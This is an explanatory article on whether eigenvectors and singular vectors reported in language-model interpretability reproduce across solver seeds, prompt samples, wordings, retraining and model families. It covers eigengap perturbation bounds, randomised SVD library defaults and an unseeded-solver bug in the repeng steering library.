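# Reproducibility of eigenvectors in language model interpretability: seeds, prompt samples and model families

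## Which eigenvectors do interpretability studies report, and what counts as reproducing one?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Interpretability research tries to find out what the network has learned and how it computes its answers. The network contains too many numbers to read one at a time, so many studies summarise them with a few eigenvectors or singular vectors, which are directions computed from a matrix, and then interpret each one. For instance, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, interpreted the leading direction among several hundred role-playing personas as a measure of how close a model is to its default assistant character.

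A label like that is a claim about the model, but the direction comes from a calculation with many arbitrary inputs: a random seed in the numerical routine, one set of prompts, one way of wording them, and one training run of one developer's model. Reproducibility here means getting the same direction after changing those inputs.

### From prompts to eigenvectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer carries a vector of d numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, where d is the model's width (4,096 in Meta's Llama 3 8B). Each layer adds to this vector, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write as h_new = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h′) in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, working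 on h′, the stream after attention has added its output. No operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so in principle one could rotate all the axes, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions rather than in single coordinates.

A researcher runs prompts through the model, records the residual stream at one layer, and stacks the vectors as the rows of an n-by-d data matrix X. Studies differ in what they use as a row. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models represent different languages, takes the vector at the last token of the prompt. Lu and colleagues average the vectors over all the tokens of a response. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) keeps the vector at every position, so M sequences of L tokens give M × L rows.

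The next step is to centre the data matrix X by subtracting its mean row from every row. The covariance matrix is then C = XᵀX/n, and its entries measure how much each pair of coordinates varies together. An eigenvector of C is a direction v that C only scales, so Cv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along v. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these eigenvectors and ranks them by eigenvalue. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a related factorisation that applies to any matrix, square or not. It writes a matrix A as UΣVᵀ, and A maps each right singular vector (a column of V) to the matching left singular vector (a column of U), scaled by a singular value. For a centred data matrix, the right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of C, so "PCA" in one paper and "SVD of the activations" in another are often the same computation.

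Suppose a model of width two gives activations (12, −3), (11, −2), (8, −5) and (9, −6) on four prompts. The mean is (10, −4), and centring leaves (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). The covariance matrix has 2.5 on the diagonal and 2 off it. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (4.5, 4.5), so the leading eigenvector, scaled to length one, is (0.71, 0.71) with eigenvalue 4.5. The other is (0.71, −0.71) with eigenvalue 0.5, so the first accounts for 90% of the variance. Without centring, the same calculation gives (0.93, −0.36) as the leading eigenvector, which is close to the direction of the mean and carries little information about how the prompts differ.

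Suppose four fresh prompts yield the leading eigenvector (−0.6, −0.8). Its cosine with the first result is −0.99. The sign is arbitrary, because −v satisfies the eigenvector equation whenever v does and a numerical routine may return either. Researchers therefore report the absolute cosine, here 0.99, which corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. The centred and uncentred vectors above have an absolute cosine of only 0.41. Researchers call a vector reproducible if the absolute cosine across repeats exceeds a chosen stability threshold, such as 0.9. Barez and colleagues warn that thresholds in this field may lack theoretical grounding and need calibrating against data.

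Sets of vectors can be compared direction by direction or by the subspace they span. If one run returns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another returns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), every absolute cosine between the runs is 0.71, yet both pairs span the same plane. Subspace overlap measures this shared span. For two sets of k perpendicular unit vectors, it is the sum of all k² squared cosines between the sets, divided by k, which gives 1 for the same span and 0 for perpendicular ones. The gap between the two measures is large in practice. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) trained sparse sets of directions on the activations of models from seven families, five times each with different seeds. After optimal matching, directions from different runs had a mean absolute cosine between 0.66 and 0.77, while a score for the shared subspace was between 0.81 and 0.89. In the Qwen model, only about 27% of the matched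 directions had an absolute cosine above 0.9.

### The matrices

Studies usually start with activation covariance, whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which activations vary most over the chosen prompts. Interpreting these directions takes a separate step. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) multiplies each of the top ten by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns residual-stream vectors into token scores, and reads off the highest-scoring tokens. In three models, the positive ends gave words such as "reasoning" and "rationale", while the negative ends mixed words of agreement with code fragments that had no clear link to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. High variance does not make a direction important. Barez and colleagues point out that much of the information of interest depends on context,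 and that PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular even though the underlying concepts may overlap.

A researcher studying one contrast can first remove other sources of variation. The matrix then holds differences between prompts that vary only in the chosen respect, and its leading vectors are the main directions in which that contrast moves the activations. *Beyond Accuracy* does this with translated problems by subtracting the average over each problem's translations, normalising the remainder and running PCA. For comparison, it factorises the eleven language means, which treats language as a fixed offset and allows at most ten directions, and runs plain PCA without language labels. These procedures measure different properties of the same activations, so a mismatch between their vectors is not a failed replication.

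Singular vectors and eigenvectors of weight matrices can be computed without prompts. An attention head scores a query vector r against a key vector s as rᵀΩs, and the top singular vectors of Ω are the pairs of query and key directions to which the head responds most strongly. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained a toy model whose true features are known and found that the top singular vectors lined up with the features the head had to detect. Their theorem guarantees an exact match only if the features are spread evenly in all directions. The true features of GPT-2 and Pythia are unknown, so for those models they tested a predicted consequence of alignment rather than alignment itself. The top singular vectors of an MLP's weight matrix show which input directions the matrix amplifies most. In bilinear MLPs, a simplified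 variant, the weights also give a symmetric matrix for each output, which has its own eigenvectors. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposes the output matrix and interprets each singular vector through its top-ranked tokens.

A layer-to-layer Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of a later layer's activations with respect to an earlier layer's, and its leading singular vectors give the directions in which small changes grow most. It depends on both the weights and the prompt. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applies the idea to a whole model, from input to predicted output. Freezing the nonlinear terms at their values for one input gives a matrix that reproduces the output with a relative error of about one in a million, but each input needs its own matrix. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, averages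 Jacobians over many prompts. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the singular vectors of this average can differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians. They also prove that a leading singular vector of the average may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the activation variance.

Gradient covariance replaces the activations in PCA with gradients. Each row is the derivative of a chosen output with respect to the residual stream, and the leading eigenvectors are the directions to which that output is most sensitive. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses the score differences between the answers A, B and C, pooled over training prompts. The Fisher information matrix extends this to the whole next-token distribution p. It is F = Σ p(y) g(y) g(y)ᵀ, summed over tokens y, where g(y) is the gradient of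 log p(y). A small step δ in the residual stream changes the distribution by about ½δᵀFδ in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) gives the last-layer form as H = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where W is the unembedding matrix, and carries it back to earlier layers through the Jacobian J as JᵀHJ.

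A reported eigenvector means little unless the study names its matrix, because covariance and Fisher information can give very different directions. *Fisher-IRG* (Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) compared the two using variants of sentences that kept or changed the meaning. From each kind of matrix, it extracted the 16 directions that best separated the two sets of variants. Across seven language models, the less stable of the two subspaces had an overlap of roughly 0.74 to 0.83 with its re-estimate from an independent sample, converted from the paper's distances. The overlap between the covariance and Fisher subspaces was 0.004 to 0.014. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a residual stream of width 4,096 would have an overlap of 0.004 on average.

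The average gradient outer product (AGOP) has a similar formula, M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ, but here f is a separate predictor that the researcher trains on labelled prompts to recognise a concept from the language model's activations. The top eigenvectors of M are the directions that most affect the predictor's output, so they depend on the labels as well as the prompts. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept in *Aggregate and conquer* (2025). MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that the team later looked for 512 concepts in work published in *Science* in February 2026.

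The eigenvectors of the empirical neural tangent kernel differ from the others in having one entry per data point rather than one per coordinate of the residual stream. For two inputs, the kernel multiplies the gradients of the model's output with respect to each weight and sums the products, so it measures how similarly the model's outputs on those inputs depend on the weights. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) compares these eigenvectors with grammatical features by absolute cosine over the same data points. Eigenvectors computed from different sets of prompts can't be compared directly by cosine, because their entries refer to different data points. The paper gives a formula that uses the kernel to extend an eigenvector to new inputs, which would allow a comparison on a common test set.

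### The ladder of repeats

Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether findings hold under new random seeds and paraphrased prompts, and reporting fragile findings along with robust ones. Repeating the analysis on a retrained model, or on a different model family, extends the same idea. In the order listed here, these checks form a graded series.

| Rung | What changes | What stays fixed | What a pass leaves open |
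|---|---|---|---|
| New solver seed | The random start of the numerical routine | Model, prompts, matrix | Whether other prompts give the same vector |
| New prompts | The prompt sample | Model, kind of prompt, template | Whether the vector belongs to the template |
| New wording | Phrasing or template | Model, subject matter | Whether one training run produced it by chance |
| Retrained model | The training seed | Architecture, training data, recipe | Whether it is peculiar to one developer's data or recipe |
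| Another family | Developer, design, training recipe | Often the prompts and the approximate size | Whether shared prompts or shared training text explain the match |

An eigenvector can reproduce across seeds and still fail to reproduce on new prompts. Four prompts are enough to define a covariance matrix, and any solver that converges will return its leading eigenvector under every seed, even if those four represent other prompts badly. There is evidence on new prompts for a simpler object, the steering vector, which is the mean difference in activations between two kinds of prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) recomputed steering vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat from random subsets of prompt pairs and compared them with a reference computed from 500 pairs. For most of 36 datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with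 150. The subsets came from the same pool as the reference, which raises the similarity. A split-half test avoids this by comparing estimates from two disjoint halves of the prompts. Neither method can detect that a vector depends on a phrase common to every prompt, which requires changing the wording.

Cosine similarity between eigenvectors is harder to interpret when the model has been retrained. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) notes that activations from different models may differ by a rotation, since the residual stream has no preferred axes. A low cosine between two training runs of equal width may therefore reflect only different axes. It can also reflect a real difference. Lin describes one-layer transformers that learn modular addition by the same method across training seeds, using waves at a few frequencies that vary with the seed. Models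 from different families may also differ in width, which leaves the cosine undefined. Lu and colleagues instead compare loadings, which measure how strongly each role projects onto the vector in each model.

These checks are cumulative only if a study runs each one in addition to the earlier ones. Two model families that receive the same 300 prompts can agree because of those prompts, so a match between families does not replace the prompt and wording checks. Eigenvectors of weights pass those two checks automatically because they are computed without prompts, so passing is not evidence that they are reproducible.

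Nearly all of this work uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Outsiders cannot record the residual stream or compute gradients through a commercial service that returns only text, and Golden's method has to alter the gradient calculation itself. Anthropic could apply the Jacobian lens to its closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it holds the weights, while Ostrow and colleagues worked with four open models. Published weights also let a second group repeat a calculation on exactly the same network, and they make it easier to compare families, as Golden does with Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi, Mistral and OLMo models. They seldom help researchers test the effect of retraining, because a developer typically releases one run of each model and few outside groups could afford another. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*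 analyses public checkpoints of up to 6.9 billion parameters but uses its own synthetic systems for the experiments that require control over training.

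## When does a matrix have a well-determined eigenvector?

Each repeat of an eigenvector calculation uses a slightly different matrix. New prompts change the estimated covariance, and retraining changes the activations. A new solver seed has a similar effect, because an approximate solver returns the eigenvectors of a matrix close to the intended one. How far an eigenvector turns depends on the size of the change and on the eigengap, the difference between its eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue. Even an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue can turn a lot after a small change if another eigenvalue is almost as large.

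### The eigengap and the Davis–Kahan bound

Let diag(a, b) be the matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the covariance matrix is diag(1.01, 1), the variance is 1.01 along the first axis, 1 along the second and somewhere in between along every other direction. The first axis is the leading eigenvector by a margin of only 1%, so a small error in the matrix can make another direction the leading eigenvector. In diag(2, 1), the margin is 100%, so the same error has little effect.

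An off-diagonal error e turns the leading eigenvector of diag(a, b) by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2e/(a − b). With e = 0.01, the leading eigenvector turns by 0.6 degrees for diag(2, 1) and by 32 degrees for diag(1.01, 1). The 32-degree turn gives an absolute cosine of 0.85 with the original eigenvector. Adding 99 to both diagonal entries of the second matrix would make its eigenvalues about 100 times larger but leave the angle unchanged, because the angle depends on a and b only through their difference.

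Larger matrices behave in the same way. Let C be a symmetric matrix with eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and add a small error tE. Greenbaum, Li and Overton (2019), in *First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors*, differentiate the eigenvector equation with respect to t, which in this case gives Ev₁ + Cv₁′ = λ₁′v₁ + λ₁v₁′. Multiplying by v_jᵀ, for any other eigenvector v_j, removes the λ₁′ term because v_j and v₁ are perpendicular, and gives v_jᵀv₁′ = v_jᵀEv₁/(λ₁ − λ_j). The error therefore turns v₁ most easily towards eigenvectors with eigenvalues close to λ₁.

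That formula is accurate only for small errors. A theorem that Davis and Kahan published in 1970 covers errors of any size, and Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, put it in a convenient form:

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / eigengap

Here ‖E‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which the error matrix stretches any vector. For an eigenvector in the middle of the ranking, the eigengap is the smaller of the gaps to the eigenvalues above and below. The usual statistical version of the theorem uses eigenvalues of both the true and estimated matrices, while the version by Yu and colleagues needs only those of the true matrix. The table shows their bound for the examples above and for an error that reverses the order of the two eigenvalues.

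| True matrix | Error | Eigengap | Bound on sin θ | Actual turn | Absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 1) | 0.01 off the diagonal | 1 | 0.02 | 0.6° | above 0.999 |
| diag(1.01, 1) | 0.01 off the diagonal | 0.01 | 2 | 32° | 0.85 |
| diag(100.01, 100) | 0.01 off the diagonal | 0.01 | 2 | 32° | 0.85 |
| diag(1.01, 1) | −0.01 and +0.01 on the diagonal | 0.01 | 2 | 90° | 0 |

The bound is uninformative once the error reaches half the eigengap, because a sine cannot exceed 1. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) similarly warns about errors that are large relative to the gap. The eigenvector may be stable even then. For example, adding 0.01 to both diagonal entries of diag(1.01, 1) leaves its eigenvectors unchanged. The bound guarantees an absolute cosine of at least 0.9 only if the error is at most about 22% of the eigengap.

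In practice, researchers know neither the error nor the eigengap exactly. For PCA on activations, *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (Subedi, Shen and Zhao, 2026) relates the error to the number of examples and to how many directions share the variance. Researchers have to calculate the eigengap from the estimated matrix, and the result can differ from the true gap. In the 32-degree case, the estimated eigenvalues are 1.016 and 0.994, so the gap appears to be 0.022 when it is actually 0.01. Eigenvalues are also more robust than eigenvectors, because none can move by more than ‖E‖ however small the gap (Weyl's inequality). Two runs can therefore give nearly the same explained variance for each component even when the components point in different directions.

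### Near-equal eigenvalues and the plane they share

When two eigenvalues are exactly equal, every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, and the solver's choice among them is arbitrary. Language data can produce such ties. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, consider a small hierarchy in which organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. They assume that a score for how often two words occur together, f(s), depends only on the number of steps s between them in the hierarchy. "Flower" and "tree" are equally far from every other word, so the terms for those other words cancel, and the contrast between "flower" and "tree" is an eigenvector with eigenvalue f(0) − f(2). The contrast between "bird" and "fish" has the same eigenvalue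 for the same reason.

These two contrasts tie for third and fourth place. A solver could just as correctly return "flower and bird against tree and fish", which matches no recognisable category. Real text breaks the tie slightly, but Nava and Wyart note that its fluctuations also mix the nearly tied directions, so they test their theory with measures designed to withstand mixing. They found the predicted order, from broad categories to narrow ones, in word2vec embeddings (an older way of turning words into vectors) and in the unembedding vectors of Google's Gemma 2B. Two contrasts can mix even when both are meaningful. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) points out that the Davis–Kahan bound depends only on the size of the gap, whether it separates signal from noise or one signal from another.

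Two eigenvectors with close eigenvalues can span a very stable plane even when each eigenvector is unstable. For a block of k eigenvectors, the bound of Yu and colleagues uses only the gaps between the block's eigenvalues and the others. For example, if diag(1.01, 1, 0.2) is perturbed by an error of norm 0.01, the two leading eigenvectors can turn by any angle within their plane or trade places. But the gap below them is 0.8, so by the bound the plane tilts by at most about 2 degrees.

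The relative position of two k-dimensional subspaces can be described precisely by their k principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. The subspace overlap introduced earlier is the average of the squared cosines, ‖UᵀV‖²_F / k, where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

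Suppose U holds the first two axes and V holds the same two axes after the 32-degree turn. UᵀV then has diagonal entries of 0.85 and off-diagonal entries of ±0.53. Both singular values are 1, so both principal angles are zero, and the overlap is (0.72 + 0.28 + 0.28 + 0.72)/2 = 1. If V instead keeps the first axis and tilts the second 60 degrees out of the plane, the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees and the overlap drops to (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.63. Two planes with principal angles of 38 degrees each would also have an overlap of about 0.63, so the angles are worth reporting along with the overlap.

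Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use subspace overlap to choose which layers to edit in a method that makes Llama 3 8B answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. They resample matched translations, recompute the leading singular vectors of the English-to-target differences, and favour layers where the resulting subspaces overlap well. To decide how many vectors to keep, they cut at the largest ratio between successive singular values. Cutting at a gap is sensible, but the ratio can be large even when the absolute gap is tiny. For example, singular values of 0.02 and 0.002 have a ratio of 10, but an error of norm 0.02 could still reverse their order.

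Often only the first one or two directions have a large eigengap. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) scores how stable each leading direction should be as a window slides along the training run of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Each score is 1 minus a constant times the squared ratio of the matrix's change to the eigengap. The first direction scores 0.82, the second and third average 0.23, and the rest are close to zero. These scores are predictions from the gaps, not measured rotations, but they are a reason for caution about giving a separate meaning to each of ten or twenty components.

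### Are the singular vectors of transformer weights unstable?

Singular vectors follow the same rule, with gaps between squared singular values in place of eigengaps, because the right singular vectors of A are the eigenvectors of AᵀA. Participants in an online forum argued over what this means for transformer weights after researchers posted a decomposition of the attention and MLP weights of GPT-2 models. The researchers converted the singular vectors into tokens and judged 70–80% of the top 50 in the later layers to be highly interpretable.

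One commenter objected that the vectors might be arbitrary mixtures, because a plot in the post seemed to show that nearly all the singular values of one attention head's output matrix were either about 10 or about 0. If two singular values are equal, rotating their two left singular vectors and their two right singular vectors by the same angle gives an equally valid decomposition. If the values are nearly equal, a little noise rotates the vectors in much the same way. Only the span of the vectors would then be meaningful.

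The researchers accepted the mathematics but replied that their plot was misleading. The matrix has rank 64, so its values drop to almost zero after the 64th, and on the plot's logarithmic scale this drop had compressed everything else. Plotting only the first 64 values showed a roughly exponential decay to about 0.6, with no value very close to its neighbours.

The reply answers the objection as stated, but whether values are "well spaced" depends on the size of the error. Published weights contain no sampling error, so even a narrow gap determines the vectors, up to the precision of the solver. The size of the gaps matters when someone rounds the weights, fine-tunes the model or asks whether another training run would give the same vectors. Exponential decay also makes the gaps smaller towards the bottom. If the 64 values fall from 10 to 0.6 by a constant ratio, neighbours differ by about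 4%, which is 0.44 at the top and less than 0.03 at the bottom. An error of norm 0.03 can turn the first right singular vector by at most about 8 degrees, by the singular-vector version of the bound from Yu and colleagues, but it could make the last two vectors trade places.

Researchers still interpret such vectors one at a time. *Beyond Components* (2025) treats the singular vectors of each attention head and MLP as independent computational units and masks them individually. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* splits MLP weights into rank-one pieces, each with one left and one right singular vector. Both approaches would be easier to judge if researchers published each vector's singular value gap along with its label.

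### Jacobians and other non-symmetric matrices

Covariance and Fisher matrices are symmetric, so their eigenvectors are perpendicular and their eigenvalues are real. A layer-to-layer Jacobian is square but generally not symmetric, so its eigenvectors (the directions it only scales) differ from its leading singular vectors (the directions it amplifies most). *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, decodes the top singular vectors of Jacobians with frozen nonlinear terms into words such as "bridge" and "highway". Those words describe the directions the Jacobian amplifies most, which are not necessarily its eigenvectors.

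Let J have the rows (1, 10) and (0, 1.1). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 1.1, and its eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), are almost parallel. J stretches the input direction (0.10, 1.00) about tenfold and turns it by 78 degrees, to (0.99, 0.11), which cannot be predicted from the eigenvalues alone.

Nearly parallel eigenvectors are also sensitive to small errors. For a general matrix, Greenbaum and colleagues give a first-order bound of κ‖E‖/eigengap on an eigenvector's relative change, where κ is the condition number of the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors. κ is 1 if the eigenvectors are perpendicular and about 200 for this J. Changing the zero in J to −0.001, an error of 1% of the eigengap, makes both eigenvalues complex and leaves no real eigenvector. In a symmetric matrix, an error and gap of the same size could turn an eigenvector by at most slightly more than 1 degree. The same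 change to J moves its singular vectors by less than 0.03 degrees.

Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix J come in pairs, a ± bi, which describe a rotation combined with scaling. J maps the plane spanned by the real and imaginary parts of the eigenvector p + iq to itself. Multiplying p + iq by any complex number of modulus 1 gives an equally valid eigenvector, with a different p and q in the same plane. The absolute cosine removes the sign ambiguity of real eigenvectors, but it doesn't remove this ambiguity if researchers compare only the real parts. They need to compare the planes instead, for instance by their principal angles.

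Complex eigenvalue pairs are normal in transformers. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) averaged each layer's Jacobian over 1,000 text samples in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, and found that about 98% of the eigenvalues were in complex pairs. They conclude that trained transformers route information through rotations. The percentage alone is weak evidence for this, because a random n × n matrix of real Gaussian numbers has only about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues (Luh, 2016, *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues*). For n = 4,096 that is 51, so nearly 99% of the eigenvalues are complex without any training.

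A comparison with OLMo at initialisation is more convincing. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the overlap between the leading 64 input and 64 output singular directions, which is 1 for a symmetric matrix. Training lowered the average overlap in OLMo's middle layers from 0.95 to 0.65. In trained Llama, the overlap rises from 0.04 at layer 2, not far above the chance level of 0.016, to 0.70 at layer 29. Much of that rise comes from the residual connection, which adds the identity matrix to every Jacobian. Without the identity matrix, the overlap stays below about 0.20 in every layer.

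Fernando and Guitchounts also argue that earlier studies missed the rotations because they relied on SVD. Singular values do leave out the rotations, but singular vectors retain that information, and the overlap measure itself uses them. Eigenvalues alone are also incomplete. When the researchers kept every eigenvalue of Llama's Jacobians and removed only the part that stops the eigenvectors from being perpendicular, the effective number of directions that survive from the first layer to the last rose from about 7 to 45. Singular vectors are therefore the better choice for studying which small changes grow across layers.

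The eigenvectors of a Jacobian are not perpendicular, so projecting an activation onto one of them picks up part of the others. Computing the correct loading requires the left eigenvectors, which satisfy wᵀJ = λwᵀ. In the example above, the activation (0, 1) has cosines of 0 and 0.01 with the eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), but writing it as a combination of them takes coefficients of −100 and 100.

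## How much does randomised SVD change the result?

Exact routines compute eigenvectors with only rounding error. For large matrices, common software libraries often switch to randomised SVD, which is faster but starts from random numbers and stops after a fixed number of steps. Its error can be much larger and changes with the solver seed.

### The algorithm

Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, describe the usual method, randomised SVD. It approximates the leading k singular vectors of an m × n matrix A in five steps:

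1. Draw a random test matrix Ω with n rows and k + p columns, filled with independent Gaussian numbers.
2. Multiply to get a "sketch", Y = AΩ, which has only k + p columns.
3. Find a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors with the same span as the columns of Y.
4. Form the small matrix B = QᵀA and compute its exact SVD, B = ŨΣVᵀ.
5. Take the columns of QŨ as the left singular vectors and those of V as the right ones, and keep the first k of each.

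The solver seed is used only in step 1. Adding p extra columns, known as oversampling, makes it more likely that the sketch's span covers the leading singular vectors, because the smaller ones slightly shift every column. Halko and colleagues find that p = 5 or 10 often gives excellent results.

The sketch gives more weight to the leading singular vectors only because their singular values are larger. Multiplying a random vector ω by A gives the sum of σᵢ(vᵢᵀω)uᵢ over all singular values σᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the matching left and right singular vectors. The random factors vᵢᵀω are all of similar size, so a direction whose singular value is 0.9 times the largest has about 0.9 times the leading direction's weight in the sketch.

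Power iterations reduce that weight by replacing A in step 2 with (AAᵀ)^q A. Each multiplication by AAᵀ scales uᵢ by σᵢ², so the singular vectors stay the same and the singular values are raised to the power 2q + 1. A ratio of 0.9 between two singular values becomes 0.9⁹ = 0.39 with q = 4 and 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21 with q = 7. A ratio of 0.5 becomes 0.002 and 0.00003. Rounding can also wipe out some of the wanted directions, so Halko and colleagues recommend making the columns perpendicular again after every multiplication. By their rule of thumb, seven iterations in single precision without this step would lose every direction with a singular value below about a third of the largest.

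Their guarantees limit the error ‖A − QQᵀA‖ from using Q to approximate the matrix. Take ten components, ten extra columns and a matrix whose smaller dimension is 4,096. Without power iterations, their theorem bounds the expected error of the full 20-column approximation at about 122 times the best possible ten-component error. The bound drops to 1.7 times that error with four iterations and 1.4 times with seven.

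A good approximation of the matrix can still contain a bad singular vector. For diag(1.01, 1), the best one-direction approximation uses the first axis and has an error of 1. Using the second axis gives an error of 1.01, only 1% worse, although its absolute cosine with the correct vector is 0. According to the manual page for *SVDRANDOMIZED* in SLEPc, a library for large eigenvalue problems, when the solver is limited to about one iteration, it returns approximate bases of the leading subspaces, but the individual singular vectors are not good approximations.

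*Randomized subspace iteration* (2018) bounds the principal angles between the computed and true subspaces. The bounds shrink as the singular values outside the subspace get smaller relative to those inside. If A has rank exactly k, the method finds the subspace exactly for any seed.

### What the libraries do by default

Researchers often run PCA through scikit-learn and may never choose a solver. According to scikit-learn's *PCA* documentation page, the automatic rule picks the randomised solver if the data are "larger than 500x500" and the user wants fewer than 80% of the possible components. The size check in the code, reproduced in watex's *Source code for sklearn.decomposition._pca*, requires only that the larger dimension exceed 500. A matrix of 300 prompts at width 4,096 therefore goes to the randomised solver for any request from 1 to 239 components, although the documentation suggests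 it would get the exact one.

How a researcher specifies the number of components can also change the solver. Requesting ten components gives the randomised method, but requesting all of them and keeping the first ten gives the exact one, as does requesting enough to explain, say, 90% of the variance. Under the automatic rule, another exact method, based on the covariance matrix, is used only for data with at most 1,000 columns and at least ten times as many rows as columns. Activations from GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, can qualify, but those from a model of width 4,096 cannot.

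PyTorch, which many researchers use to run the models, has two randomised functions, svd_lowrank and pca_lowrank. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch._lowrank*, their defaults use fewer random vectors and fewer iterations than scikit-learn's PCA. The table compares the defaults for a few hundred prompts at width 4,096.

| Default | scikit-learn PCA | PyTorch low-rank functions |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | Randomised for most requests | Always randomised |
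| Random vectors | Requested components plus 10 | 6 in total |
| Power iterations | 7, or 4 for requests of at least 10% of the smaller dimension | 2 |
| What a ratio of 0.9 becomes | 0.21, or 0.39 with 4 iterations | 0.59 |
| Solver seed | None | None |

PyTorch's default of 6 is the total size of the sketch, so a user who keeps all six vectors has no oversampling. The documentation says two iterations are more than enough in most cases. It recommends these functions for huge sparse matrices and advises against them for ordinary dense matrices, where the exact routine is about ten times faster.

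With no solver seed, both libraries draw random numbers from a global generator. A script that seeds this generator at the top gives the same vectors on every run, until someone inserts another random operation before the PCA. Software updates can also affect reproducibility. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *randomized_svd*, the function that computes the decomposition, version 1.2 changed the default seed from 0 to none. A script that calls the function directly may have given identical results on every run before the update and different ones afterwards.

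### Steep and flat spectra

Whether the missing seed matters depends on the singular values. Suppose a centred matrix of 300 prompts has a leading singular value of 1 and 298 others, all equal to r. A random vector lies mostly along the 298 other directions, and the power iterations have to shrink that part. For Gaussian test vectors, the tangent of the angle between the computed and exact leading vectors is typically about 5.3 × r¹⁵ with scikit-learn's defaults for one component, and 7.4 × r⁵ with PyTorch's. The errors of two runs are nearly orthogonal, so the absolute cosine between the two computed vectors is roughly the square of either one's cosine with the exact vector.

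| Other singular values (r) | scikit-learn: cosine with exact vector | scikit-learn: cosine between two seeds | PyTorch: cosine with exact vector | PyTorch: cosine between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

This is a harsh example, because real singular values usually keep falling after the first. The exact leading vector is still well determined in every row. Even with r = 0.9, the second variance is 0.81 of the first, an eigengap of 19%, so the instability comes entirely from the solver. In the last row, scikit-learn's vector is 47 degrees from the exact one, yet the variance along it is about 90% of the true maximum.

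A narrow gap between the first two singular values is much less of a problem for the solver if the later values are small. Suppose the first two values are 1.01 and 1, and the rest are at most 0.1. The sketch then captures the plane of the first two singular vectors almost perfectly, and the exact SVD in step 4 separates them. Every seed gives the same two vectors, although a slightly different set of prompts could rotate them. The solver seed therefore matters mainly when many singular values are close to the largest one.

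### An unseeded solver in repeng

The Python library repeng computes steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The library's developer, vgel, explains in *representation engineering* that the method records the hidden states for pairs of positive and negative examples, subtracts one from the other, and uses the first principal component of the differences at each layer. With one component and a typical model width, scikit-learn's automatic rule selects the randomised solver.

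In *Two bugs in repeng*, bamdad reports that the library called this solver without a seed, so identical inputs gave a different vector on every run. Users could easily miss the problem because the vectors for strong concepts hardly changed. For weak or abstract concepts, the cosine between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90 (angles of 59 to 26 degrees). bamdad reported the problem in GitHub issue 78, with a demonstration that needs no language model. The proposed fix, in pull request 79, changes one line to select scikit-learn's exact solver, which draws no random numbers.

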